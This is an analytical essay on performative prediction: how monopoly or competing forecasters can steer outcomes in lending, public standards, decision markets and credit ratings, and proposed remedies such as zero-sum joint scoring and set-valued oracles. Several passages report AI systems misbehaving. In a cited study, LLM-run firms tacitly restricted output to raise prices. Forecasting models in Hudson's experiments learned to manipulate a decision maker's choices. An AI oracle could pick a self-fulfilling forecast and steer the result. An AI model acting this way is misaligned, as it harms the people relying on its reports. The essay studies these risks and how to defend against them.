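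With one cutoff for everyone, this lender has little performative power. Raising the cutoff from 62.5 to 72.5 changes scores by an average of only 1 point, compared with a bound of 20, because most applicants are too far from either cutoff to react. A lender that could set each applicant a personal target could move almost everyone's score by 10 points. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation gives the firm the most power it can have. Outside options reduce this power. If applicants could get credit elsewhere that was worth 6 points of effort, Δγ would drop to 4, and the personalising lender's power would drop to roughly 4 points.

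### Two firms and no power

Proposition 7 adds a second firm offering a perfect substitute, and each person goes to whichever firm treats them better. At the symmetric equilibrium, where both firms use the same cutoff and neither would gain by changing it, each firm's performative power is zero.

With two lenders, each can win all the applicants by setting a slightly lower cutoff than the other. They keep undercutting each other until the average loan earns nothing, which happens when they accept everyone who started with a score of 25 or above. These borrowers' chances of repayment range from 20% to 80% and average 50%. Since applicants will add up to 10 points to their scores, the cutoff is 35.

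If either lender now raises its cutoff, all its applicants go to the rival, whose cutoff is still 35, and they behave as before. A lender that lowers its cutoff attracts everyone, but fewer than 20% of the extra borrowers repay, so it loses money. Hardt and colleagues exclude loss-making actions from F. None of the remaining actions changes anyone's behaviour, so P = 0.

The paper compares this to Bertrand competition, the textbook model of two sellers setting prices for identical goods. A seller who charges more than the rival gets no customers, and one who charges less than cost loses money, so two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost. The monopolist forecaster's extra 10 points on the cutoff correspond to a monopoly seller's markup.

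The result depends heavily on excluding loss-making actions. A lender with a rich owner could lower its cutoff, absorb the losses and change what many applicants do. A forecaster subsidised by a government or a large company might be in the same position. The finding of zero steering power also applies to each firm separately. Applicants who started between 25 and 35 still raise their scores to 35, so the lenders' common rule shapes their behaviour even though neither lender can change the rule alone and stay solvent.

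### Many forecasters with small shares

Hardt and colleagues also study a "mixture economy", in which C firms have the same loss function and each person picks one of them at random. A change in one firm's predictions affects only about one person in C, so the firm has at most 1/C of a monopolist's power. They show that in equilibrium, each firm's loss exceeds the lowest it could achieve by learning alone by at most L_z times the firm's power. As C grows, this gap vanishes and the symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point.

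The event with a natural probability of 30% shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose its probability now moves halfway from 30% to the average of C forecasts, and each forecaster minimises squared error given what the others publish. With two or more forecasters, each publishes (0.3 − a)/(1 − 2a), where a = 0.5/C is the weight of one forecast in the event's probability.

| Forecasters | Each publishes | Resulting probability | Average penalty |
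|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 25% | 27.5% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 27.8% | 28.9% | 0.206 |
| Very many | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Any number, colluding | 0% | 15% | 0.15 |

Competition works well here. With ten forecasters, both the forecasts and the probability are close to 30%. But the average penalty rises as the forecasts become more honest, so a public that judged forecasters by their scores would conclude that the monopolist was the best.

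A single forecaster who only learned and never tried to exploit people's reactions would also end up publishing 30%. In this model, competition works by removing the incentive to steer, and a monopolist who lacked that incentive for some other reason would do no worse.

If all C firms collude, their power adds up to a monopolist's and they choose the performatively optimal point. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership, where the same large investors hold shares in many competitors, as one reason firms might collude. Automated firms may also keep competition weak. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language models set the output of six firms of unequal size. The three largest almost always produced less than they would have in competitive equilibrium, and prices were about 8% to 20% above equilibrium. When the experimenters required the largest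 firm, or the largest two, to make the best response to the market, prices fell close to equilibrium. The experiment concerned production and pricing, and forecasters have no output to restrict, but it suggests that the number of firms is a poor guide to how much they compete.

### From lenders to public forecasters

In the lending model, applicants who face a higher cutoff at one lender are themselves worse off there, so they go to the other. This makes sense for them whatever other applicants do. People in the model consider only their own gains and losses, not each other's choices, so the model has no focal points.

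By contrast, someone among the 80% who want the majority standard loses nothing when her forecaster switches from "10%" to "90%", provided everyone else switches too. She has no reason to leave, and a rival has nothing better to offer her. Even if she prefers B, she is in the same position as the sceptic, and a rival with few readers can't help her.

The reader's outside option also differs from the applicant's. An applicant's alternative source of credit has a fixed value β, whereas ignoring the forecaster becomes less attractive to the reader as more people follow it. A larger audience therefore increases Δγ, which raises the limit on the forecaster's power. This is nearly the opposite of the mixture economy, where a firm with a tenth of the audience has at most a tenth of the power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a firm's power over a whole population is at least its power over a subgroup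 multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. The firm's power could be far above that minimum when people who don't read the forecast copy those who do.

The models also assume that each person deals with one firm, but anyone can read several public forecasts. The results probably apply best where people respond to predictions separately, as when a health forecast leads a patient to change her diet, and worst to standards, bank runs and elections with a bandwagon effect.

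Even where the models fit, an outcome that no single firm steers is also one that nobody endorsed. The lenders reached the cutoff of 35 by undercutting each other. Neither wanted it, since both earn nothing, and no applicant or public body chose it. It may well be better for applicants than a cutoff of 72.5, but showing that requires a separate argument, as Hardt and colleagues accept when they treat power and harm as distinct concepts.

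In the choice between A and B, forecasts of "10%" and "90%" are both performatively stable. The theorem about many firms shows only that the firms approach a stable point, and which one they reach depends on where they start.

### When several learners share a population

The equilibrium results don't show how forecasters reach an equilibrium. They usually do it by retraining, which means fitting a model to the latest data, publishing, waiting for people to react and fitting again. With the 30% event, a lone forecaster who starts at 70% sees a probability of 50%, publishes that, sees 40%, and gradually approaches 30%. In the choice between A and B, a forecaster who starts at 70% sees a share of 90% and stays there, while one who starts at 30% ends at 10%, so the first forecast determines which standard wins.

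Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a theorem that a single learner's retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. With several learners, each one's data also depend on what the others publish. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium each learner allows for its own effect on the data, as the forecasters in the table did, while in a performatively stable equilibrium each learner simply does its best on the data it sees. They find that Nash equilibria are generally hard to compute, but that learners can reach performatively stable ones efficiently under fairly mild conditions.

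Convergence can fail when reactions are strong. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several agents who predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price. Each agent has some influence on the outcome, which for a fund might be its capital, and the collective influence is the sum. After each round, the agents adjust their models at some learning rate. If the learning rates are small enough for the given influences, the agents converge to a stable point that is also optimal. But every fixed learning rate has what the paper calls a carrying capacity, a level of collective influence beyond which the system can become chaotic, so that the predictions never settle and tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

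In one of the simulations, the stable value of the model's main parameter is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a collective influence of 14, the formula takes the parameter from 0.2 to about 1.00, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and it keeps fluctuating chaotically. The chaos persists when the agents learn only from noisy estimates. With smaller learning rates, the parameter converges to 0.7.

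Piliouras and Yu ask whether "too many cooks" can spoil prediction. In their theorem, chaos depends on the forecasters' total influence, so one forecaster with enough influence produces the same chaos as several. Splitting a monopolist into five forecasters, each with a fifth of its influence, would leave that total unchanged. New entrants can cause chaos if they add influence, as new hedge funds with fresh capital would. In their equations, the outcome also moves against the predictions and there is only one stable point, so the model describes traffic or contrarian trading better than a society choosing a standard.

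Later work tries to drop the assumption that reactions are weak. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) tests a new algorithm in a simulated market where 28 countries choose how much to export. The algorithm reached a stable equilibrium within 10 rounds. Ordinary retraining had difficulty reaching one, and methods that assumed a linear response to the learners' decisions oscillated.

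Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, go further by letting learners randomise. They consider "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a learner runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable however people respond. The same holds with several learners. Other researchers have shown that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when people react strongly, even if one exists. Randomising avoids this problem.

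One of their examples resembles the crowd-avoiding group described earlier. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest data makes the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past data, which is a no-regret method here, brings them ever closer to one half. As in Perdomo's earlier result, the forecasts succeed only on average, and each one still misses by about half.

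Randomising doesn't help with the choice between A and B either. A forecaster who published "10%" half the time and "90%" the other half would be right every time. This mixture would meet Farina and Perdomo's definition of stability, but so would always publishing "10%" or always publishing "90%".

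## Formal models: scoring forecasters against each other, or fixing one forecaster's choice by rule

In some of the market models, competition weakened steering by making it unprofitable. Researchers have also proposed more direct remedies. One is to reward forecasters for outperforming each other, so that they have no motive to steer outcomes. Another is to keep a single forecaster and fix in advance the rule that determines its report, so that it cannot choose a report for its effect on the outcome.

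### When accuracy rewards bad advice

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for them can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecast with the smallest expected error is exactly 70%, and a patient who receives it gets no extra care.

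A forecaster can still steer the hospital's choice when it gives conditional forecasts. Suppose the hospital asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, and chooses whichever treatment has the lower risk of death. It can only check the forecast for the treatment it gives. If the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the outcome is easier to predict without it. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore does best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, so that the hospital withholds it.

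In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this problem is general. Suppose a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, and pays a lone forecaster by a symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike. No such rule can guarantee that the forecaster reports honestly and the decision maker chooses the best action.

The Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, shows how this happens. Suppose a city can prevent a flood by building a wall, which works with probability 60%, or by dredging the river, which works with probability 10%. If an event has probability p and the forecast is x, the expected Brier loss is

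p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first term is the part of the loss that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. An honest forecaster gives the wall a 60% chance of preventing the flood and dredging a 10% chance. The city builds the wall, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.24. If the forecaster gives the wall a 5% chance instead, the city dredges and the expected loss falls to 0.09. The false forecast incurs no penalty because nobody builds the wall, and the forecast for dredging was honest. But the city's chance of preventing the flood has dropped from 60% to 10%.

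Decision markets have the same difficulty. In these markets, traders bet on what would follow from each action, and the prices determine which action a decision maker takes. Othman and Sandholm showed that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by bringing about a worse decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites this result as an obstacle to using markets this way.

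Two known solutions work with a lone forecaster, and each has a drawback. One is for the city to let the forecaster choose the action and pay them a share of the benefit, but the city would first have to put a value on every outcome. Valuing outcomes is feasible for a flood but much harder for a choice between standards that suit different firms.

The city could also choose partly at random. Suppose it dredges 1% of the time regardless of the forecasts, and multiplies the forecaster's penalty by 100 when it does. If it adjusts the penalty for the wall in the same way, the expected penalty is the sum of the losses for both actions, so the forecaster gains nothing by swaying the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters then have reason to be honest as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people often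 can't commit to taking a terrible action, even rarely. For example, a hospital could hardly withhold care from one patient in a hundred to keep its forecaster honest.

### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters. The city asks both to forecast the outcome of each action, believes the more favourable forecast for each, and takes the action that then looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls this the optimistic decision rule. Once the city sees the outcome, it pays each forecaster the other's Brier loss minus their own, so the payments are zero-sum. With more than two forecasters, the city compares each with the average of the others.

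The subtraction removes the motive to steer. Both forecasters face the same unavoidable loss, p(1 − p), so it cancels, and the payment depends only on who was closer to the true probability. A lone forecaster gains from dredging because dredging lowers its unavoidable loss, but here dredging lowers the rival's loss by the same amount.

| What the forecasters do | City's choice | Expected losses (first, second) | Zero-sum payment to the first |
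|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Wall | 0.24, 0.24 | 0 |
| The first says 5% for the wall | Wall | 0.54, 0.24 | −0.30 |
| Both say 5% for the wall | Dredging | 0.09, 0.09 | 0 |
| The first says 70% for dredging | Dredging | 0.45, 0.09 | −0.36 |

When both forecasters make the wall look worse than it is, neither gains, and either could do better by telling the truth. The city would believe the honest forecast of 60% and build the wall, and the honest forecaster would gain 0.30 while the other lost the same amount. Lying together is therefore not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the city takes its preferred action and both forecasts for that action are honest.

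Forecasts for the action that the city rejects are less reliable. In this example, either forecaster could put dredging anywhere below 60% without losing anything. A rival could punish a wrong number only by exaggerating by more than 50 points to get the city to dredge. Hudson's decision rule makes every forecast honest by choosing an action the forecasters disagree on whenever there is one. But it works only if both forecasters know the exact probabilities. With slight errors, they would disagree about everything, and the city's choice would be close to random.

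The optimistic rule is also demanding, because the decision maker has to ignore the more pessimistic forecast even when the two conflict. Averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences are reasonably consistent. With three or more, a shared falsehood can persist because no single forecaster can move the average far enough to expose it.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so having several forecasters isn't enough. Suppose the city paid each forecaster for their own accuracy. If both understated the wall's value, each would have a loss of 0.09, and one who switched to the truth would have a loss of 0.24. Honesty would also be an equilibrium, but both forecasters would prefer the dishonest one. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident, which is a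 reason not to expect ordinary competition between forecasting firms to provide them.

The experimental evidence comes from a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences tended to take the actions that the forecasts favoured. Hudson's training method rewarded the forecasting models for influencing the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became the most accurate of all on the actions taken, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

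In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other reduced the manipulation faster and further than just ceasing to reward influence. This is encouraging for AI developers, who might otherwise train forecasters only on past events that the forecasts couldn't have affected. A contributor to the forum discussion *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* doubts that such training would give a forecaster the right incentives once its forecasts do affect events. Hudson's simulation is still far from forecasting a real economy, and Hudson calls for tests with real data.

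In these experiments the rivals were two versions of one model. A company with a forecasting monopoly could therefore run the contest internally. That would count as competition under the theorem, but the public would still get forecasts from only one company.

### Shared information and collusion

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, a forecaster can gain from a rival's mistakes, which may require getting the decision maker to act on them. Suppose the second forecaster wrongly thinks that dredging works with probability 80%, and the city averages the forecasts. If the first forecaster honestly says 10%, dredging averages 45% and the wall 60%, so the city builds the wall. But if the first forecaster anticipates the mistake and says 25% for the wall, the wall's average falls to 42.5%, the city dredges, and the first forecaster gains 0.49 from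 the rival's error. Under the optimistic rule, the first forecaster wouldn't have to lie, because the rival's 80% would be enough to make the city dredge.

Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work, and points out that slight differences between the two forecasts in the experiments did not lead to dishonesty. But those differences came from random variation within one model, and two firms with separate data could disagree much more.

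Zero-sum payment is fairly resistant to collusion for money, because the payments always add up to zero and leave colluding forecasters no joint profit to share. In the market models, by contrast, colluding firms recovered all of a monopolist's power. But zero-sum payment offers little protection against forecasters who collude for some other reason. If one investor owns a dredging company and both forecasters, the forecasters can both say 5% for the wall without losing money. Either could still earn 0.30 by departing from that forecast, but the other would lose the same amount, so the investor would gain nothing overall. Two AI systems with the same blind spots could produce the same result without colluding, because neither would detect the other's error.

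### Forecasts to a whole public

In Hudson's model, someone chooses an action and commits to a decision rule. This describes a hospital or a city government reasonably well, but when a society chooses between standards A and B, millions of people react to a forecast and nobody decides for all of them.

A publisher could adapt the model by treating "publish 10%" and "publish 90%" as the actions. It would privately ask two forecasters what would follow from each and pay them by the zero-sum rule. The forecasters would have no motive to favour either action, but the publisher would have to choose one, so the power to steer the outcome would pass to the publisher.

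The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. A forecaster could predict that she won't enjoy her meal, which might lead her to order something cheap and so make the forecast come true. Long lists are manageable because the decision maker can keep asking which half contains the best action, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions. But no list of the publisher's options would include everything that millions of readers might do.

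If a forecaster publishes one number, rewarding accuracy generally doesn't even make that number self-consistent. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, including Hudson, prove that for every scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, there are cases where the only self-consistent forecast does not have the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, a forecast strictly between 0 and 100% is almost never both self-consistent and the one with the best expected score.

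One of their examples is a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The forecast affects the probability of a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. But the best forecast under the Brier score is 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and gives an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%. A forecaster who cares only about the score would therefore make a run almost certain at a bank that could have survived.

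When there are only two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as we like to a self-consistent one, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the outcome's probability responds to the forecast. But the rewards for accuracy can vary absurdly between probabilities, which Oesterheld and colleagues compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. The rule also favours either the highest or the lowest of the self-consistent forecasts, so the forecaster still has a reason to steer the outcome. With more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one.

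To see how large the errors might be, they simulated 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter of the simulations. The responses were all linear and the forecaster knew them exactly, so these figures measure the effect of the incentives alone.

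Zero-sum payment can help with public forecasts when there is only one self-consistent forecast. In the earlier drift example, two forecasters who minimised their own squared errors both published 10%. If instead they receive the difference between their losses, the payment to the first is

(x₂ − p)² − (x₁ − p)² = (0.5x₂² − 0.3x₂) − (0.5x₁² − 0.3x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two forecasts and p = 0.15 + 0.25(x₁ + x₂) is the probability they produce, halfway between 30% and their average. The first forecaster controls only the last bracket, which is smallest when x₁ is 30%. The same is true of the second forecaster, so both publish 30% and both are right.

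In the choice between A and B, the same payment can create a new motive to steer. Suppose the 80% who want the majority standard follow the average of two forecasts, and both forecasters publish "90%". If one switches to "9%", the average falls to 49.5%, only 10% of people take A, and the rival is wrong by 80 points. If both publish "10%", either can do the reverse by switching to "90%". Each forecaster therefore has a reason to upset any outcome the two had settled on. People may not average conflicting forecasts in practice, but the example still shows that Hudson's result doesn't extend to a whole public.

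### Two forecasters who read each other

A forecaster with no motive to steer can still end up choosing between outcomes. One proposal for safe AI forecasting is to build a system with no model of itself, so that it can't take account of its own influence. The forum post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that this may fail if two such systems each learn what the other has predicted.

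Suppose system 1 forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible. It has information that an important person will soon consult system 2 and act on the answer, and that system 2 is usually right. A story in which system 2 is wrong is therefore implausible. System 1 revises the predicted answer to fit what happens next, then revises what happens next to fit the new answer. It stops when the two agree, having found a self-consistent forecast without accounting for its own influence.

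In a reply to a question about this argument, its apparent author concedes that the predicted outcome wouldn't happen "for sure", because a revision that repairs one part of the story can spoil another, so a system that makes only small improvements could get stuck. The apparent author still argues that a self-consistent forecast would be among the most plausible stories, so a good enough search would tend to find it. Nobody has shown how often real systems search like this.

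A model of repeated forecasting needs fewer assumptions. Suppose two systems take turns, each forecasting what will happen given the other's latest published forecast. Their forecasts follow the same path as those of a single forecaster that retrains on its own results. Adding a second forecaster that reads the first one's forecasts is therefore no safeguard in the choice between standards A and B, because the opening forecast still determines which one wins.

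The post suggests asking each system what would happen if everybody ignored its forecasts and those of any other powerful predictor. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this condition becomes false once anyone reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what people believe, the answer describes a hypothetical situation rather than the one its readers are in.

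### One forecaster with no choice left

Heitzig's June 2026 preprint proposes removing the forecaster's choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, while leaving its influence in place. The forecaster is an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. In the main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and the answer affects her chances because her investors read it too. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate if the oracle gave it. An oracle that picked one would be deciding the company's future for reasons unrelated to the question. Heitzig wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities instead.

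If the only requirement is that the resulting probability lie somewhere in the set, the oracle would still have a choice, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet it. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 100% also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. Readers may narrow a set down and act on part of it, so the set has to contain every probability that could result from their doing so, and nothing else. In symbols, if f(C) is the probability of success after the oracle reports the set C, the report must satisfy

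C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

where C′ stands for any part of C, including the empty set. The empty set represents a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline, the probability of success if the oracle says nothing.

The right-hand side never shrinks when C grows, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution, called the least fixed point. Unlike the 1954 theorem about public forecasts, this one doesn't require continuity and gives a single answer. The oracle has to report the least fixed point, which is a set. If the oracle's answers have no influence, the set contains one number, the ordinary forecast.

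For a simple question about a probability, Heitzig suggests restricting reports to intervals. Under three conditions, the interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast people would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly asking for an updated number. The conditions are that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and people never react more extremely to a range than they would to the numbers inside it.

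The founder's baseline is 40%. If people acted on a forecast of 40%, the probability of success would fall to about 31%. A forecast of 31% would reduce it to 23%, and so on down to 10%. The oracle therefore reports "10% to 40%". In the drift example, the baseline of 30% is self-consistent, so the oracle just reports "30%".

Without those conditions, the smallest set can have gaps. Heitzig also considers a founder who is unsettled by ambiguity, so a wide range pulls the outcome back towards 40%. If reports don't have to be intervals, the smallest set in this case contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points up to 40%. It leaves out 33%, for example, which would be hard to explain to an investor.

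### Who sets the rule and the baseline

One could object that the discretion has moved to whoever designs the oracle, and Heitzig partly agrees. The founder's report leaves out 80% and 90% because the baseline happens to lie below 80%, the tipping point between the good and bad outcomes. A more even-handed rule would require the report to include every self-consistent forecast, which gives "10% to 90%". Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision".

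The choice of interval matters a great deal when people are choosing between A and B. In the version where people's thresholds are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, if 45% would take A without a forecast, the smallest interval is "10% to 45%". Every number in it is below half, so the 80% can infer that B will win, and the report steers them as firmly as "10%" would. The even-handed report of "10% to 90%" would steer nobody, but people who need to coordinate would have to look for another cue.

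The person who picks between these rules still has less power than a forecaster who picks between outcomes. A general rule applies to many questions, and its author can't know which standard, bank or candidate it will favour. Critics can also read the rule and check that the oracle follows it. This should largely satisfy people who object to the forecaster's discretion, although those who object to the lack of authorisation would still want to know who approved the rule. Starting from the baseline also introduces a conservative bias. A startup that would struggle without a forecast gets a gloomy one, even though an optimistic forecast would also have come true.

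The baseline is a bigger problem because somebody has to estimate it for each question. If 55% would take A without a forecast, the report becomes "55% to 90%" and A wins. A ten-point change in the estimate is enough to reverse the outcome, and near 50% a much smaller change would be enough. Anyone who wanted B could lower the estimate slightly, and the result would appear to confirm the lowered estimate.

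Heitzig proposes that one network predict how people would react to each possible report, and that a separate search find the least fixed point. The developer would train the network only on accuracy and keep the search's choice of report from affecting that training. This removes the network's incentive to favour an outcome, but it doesn't supply the missing data, because, as Heitzig notes, only the report that the oracle actually makes has an outcome to compare it with.

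Hudson's payments have the same gap. Two forecasters could estimate the baseline by forecasting what would happen if the oracle issued no report, but they would have no strict incentive to make that forecast accurate if the oracle always issued one. For recurring questions, such as monthly forecasts of the same price, an overseer could occasionally withhold the report at random and compare the outcome with the estimated baseline. For a one-off choice of standard, the overseer could rely only on surveys.

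## Formal models: several public forecasts in a coordination problem

Under both Hudson's payments and Heitzig's rule, the public reacts to a single report. In practice a second forecaster can usually publish a different number, and the outcome then depends on which forecaster each person listens to. In the market model with perfect substitutes, competition left each firm with no steering power, but the people in that model didn't care what anyone else did, whereas the 80% who want the majority standard care mainly about what others choose.

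As before, 10% of people always take standard A and 10% never do. Suppose that each of the 80% reads one forecaster, believes it, and takes A if it puts A's share at 50% or more. If s is the fraction of the 80% whose forecaster favours A, then

A's share = 10% + 80% × s

### A larger forecaster and a smaller one

Suppose 60% of this group follow one forecaster and 40% follow another. The forecaster with more followers publishes "90%" and the other publishes "10%". A then gets 10% + 48% = 58%, so the forecasts are off by 32 and 48 percentage points.

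The larger forecaster can easily correct its number by publishing "58%", because its followers still take A and the forecast comes true. The smaller forecaster's only accurate forecast is "90%". If it publishes anything below 50%, A's share stays at 58%, so the forecast is at least 8 points too low. If it publishes 50% or more, its own followers take A as well, which raises A's share to 90%. Once it publishes "90%", the larger forecaster moves to "90%" too.

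Now suppose both forecasters start at "10%". If the larger one switches to "58%", its forecast is right, and the smaller one has to switch to A as well to stay accurate. If the smaller one switches alone, A gets only 10% + 32% = 42%, so a forecast of 50% or more is wrong. When both care about accuracy, the larger forecaster decides which standard wins, much as a monopolist would.

This assumes that the 80% look at only one forecast and never change forecaster. Both assumptions probably understate the larger forecaster's power. Someone who follows the smaller forecaster, but sees both forecasts and knows the size of each audience, can work out that A will win and choose A. Followers may also leave a forecaster that put them in the minority. If a quarter of the smaller forecaster's audience left after each such mistake, its following would fall from 40% to 30% and then to about 23%. The larger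 forecaster would have the better record because it had the larger audience, even if the two were equally well informed. A public that chose forecasters by their records could turn a small early lead into a monopoly.

### Three equal forecasters

With three equal followings, each forecaster guides about 26.7% of the population. If two favour A and one favours B, A gets 53.3% from the two forecasters' followers and 10% from the rest of the population, or about 63% in total. The dissenter forecasts a share below 50% for A, which is wrong by at least 13 points. If all three forecasters start in agreement, none can switch the outcome alone.

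Two forecasters can steer the outcome together. If both move to "37%", A gets 10% + 26.7% = 36.7%, so their forecasts come true and the third forecaster has to join them to be right. The two might move together because they share an owner or copy each other's methods. If all three are independent and care only about accuracy, whichever standard their forecasts first agree on will win, even if none of them chose it.

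In this example, the important threshold for a regulator is half of the audience. A forecaster with 45% could bring A up to only 46% if the others opposed it. But if the others had 35% and 20%, any two of the three would form a majority, so the smallest would be as useful an ally as the second largest. The safe limit is also lower if the committed minorities are unequal. If 15% always took A and 5% never did, a forecaster with 44% of the followers could make A win without allies, while one who wanted B would need more than 56%.

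### How rival coalitions last

The aim of being accurate pushes these forecasters towards agreement, so they need another motive to maintain rival coalitions. Suppose the smaller of two forecasters, with 40% of the followers, would lose readers if it predicted a win for A. It publishes "49%", its followers choose B, and A gets 58%. If it values its readers' loyalty more than avoiding the 9-point error, it will keep publishing forecasts like this.

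Disagreement reduces accuracy more when the dissenting forecaster has fewer followers. It would miss by at least 20 points with a quarter of the followers, but hardly miss with half. If one forecaster published "50%" and the other "49%", A would get exactly 50%, and the only error would be one point. Two coalitions of equal size can therefore form around forecasts that are almost identical and almost true.

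The smaller forecaster's followers also need a reason to stay with B. Suppose a standard is worth one point to its users for every per cent of the population that uses it, and these followers get a bonus from B because they prefer it. With A at 58%, someone who stays with B gets 42 points plus the bonus, and someone who leaves gets 58, so anyone with a bonus above 16 stays. If a monopolist had published "90%" for A, staying with B would give 10 points plus the bonus, compared with 90 for A, so only someone with a bonus above 80 would stay. A second forecaster therefore helps people with milder preferences for B to resist switching, because more people stay with B alongside them.

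Resisting may still leave them worse off. With a bonus of 30, they get 72 points in the divided society but would get 90 if everyone in the 80% took A. Any one of them who switched to A alone would get only 58. With a bonus of 60, they get 102 points in the divided society, which is more than they would get under A. They break even at a bonus of 48. The larger forecaster's followers get 58 points instead of 90 in either case. Rival coalitions can therefore protect a minority with a strong preference, but they can also keep people in a split that leaves them worse off than if they had all given way.

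### Credit ratings as focal points

Economists have studied a similar choice between outcomes in credit markets. A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay, and it affects the borrower's interest rate. In *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) argue that ratings can serve as focal points when investors could settle on more than one set of expectations. Boot and Milbourn (2002) set out the mechanism in a working paper with the same title.

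In their model, good firms can choose a safe project or a risky one, while bad firms have only risky projects. Investors can't see which project a firm chooses. Suppose each firm borrows 100, the safe project pays 210 for certain, and the risky one pays 260 half the time and nothing otherwise. If 60% of firms are good and investors expect them to choose the safe project, investors expect 80% of loans to be repaid, so they ask for 125 back on each. A good firm would then keep 85 from the safe project but only 67.50 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the safe project.

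If investors expect every firm to take risks, they ask for 200. The safe project now leaves the good firm with 10, while the risky one leaves it with 30 on average, because a firm that fails repays nothing. So the firm takes the risk, as the investors expected.

A rating can determine the outcome because some investors have to follow it. Many pension funds, for example, are allowed to buy only highly rated debt. With these numbers, a good firm plays safe if its average repayment is below 160, which happens once just over 53% of investors lend at 125. If 80% of firms are good, 45% is enough. The other investors know that enough investors must follow the rating, so they lend at 125 too. The rating has this effect in the model even though it reveals nothing new.

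Boot and Milbourn also stress that rating agencies bargain with firms. An agency considering a downgrade first puts the firm "on watch", and the firm can avoid the downgrade by promising, for instance, to reduce its debt by a deadline. The agency can therefore use its influence over investors to change what the firm does, which goes well beyond forecasting. This is good for lenders when it prevents excessive risk.

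Boot and Milbourn's model has only one agency, but a second could cause trouble. Suppose ratings bind 60% of investors, split equally between two agencies, and only one agency gives the firm a safe rating. The other agency's followers can't lend, so the first agency's followers make up 43% of the remaining lenders (30 out of 70), short of the 53% needed to keep the firm safe. If the unbound investors expect the firm to choose the risky project, it does, although a single agency could have kept it safe. Boot and Milbourn suggest that ratings are most valuable when investors' beliefs diverge, but that beliefs may diverge too far for an agency to bring them together. They acknowledge that this goes beyond their formal model.

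### When the harsher rating wins

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011) models competition between two rating agencies. In the model, a borrower pays more interest when its rating falls, either because its loan contract has a clause called a rating trigger or because it has to keep replacing short-term loans. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported having rating triggers.

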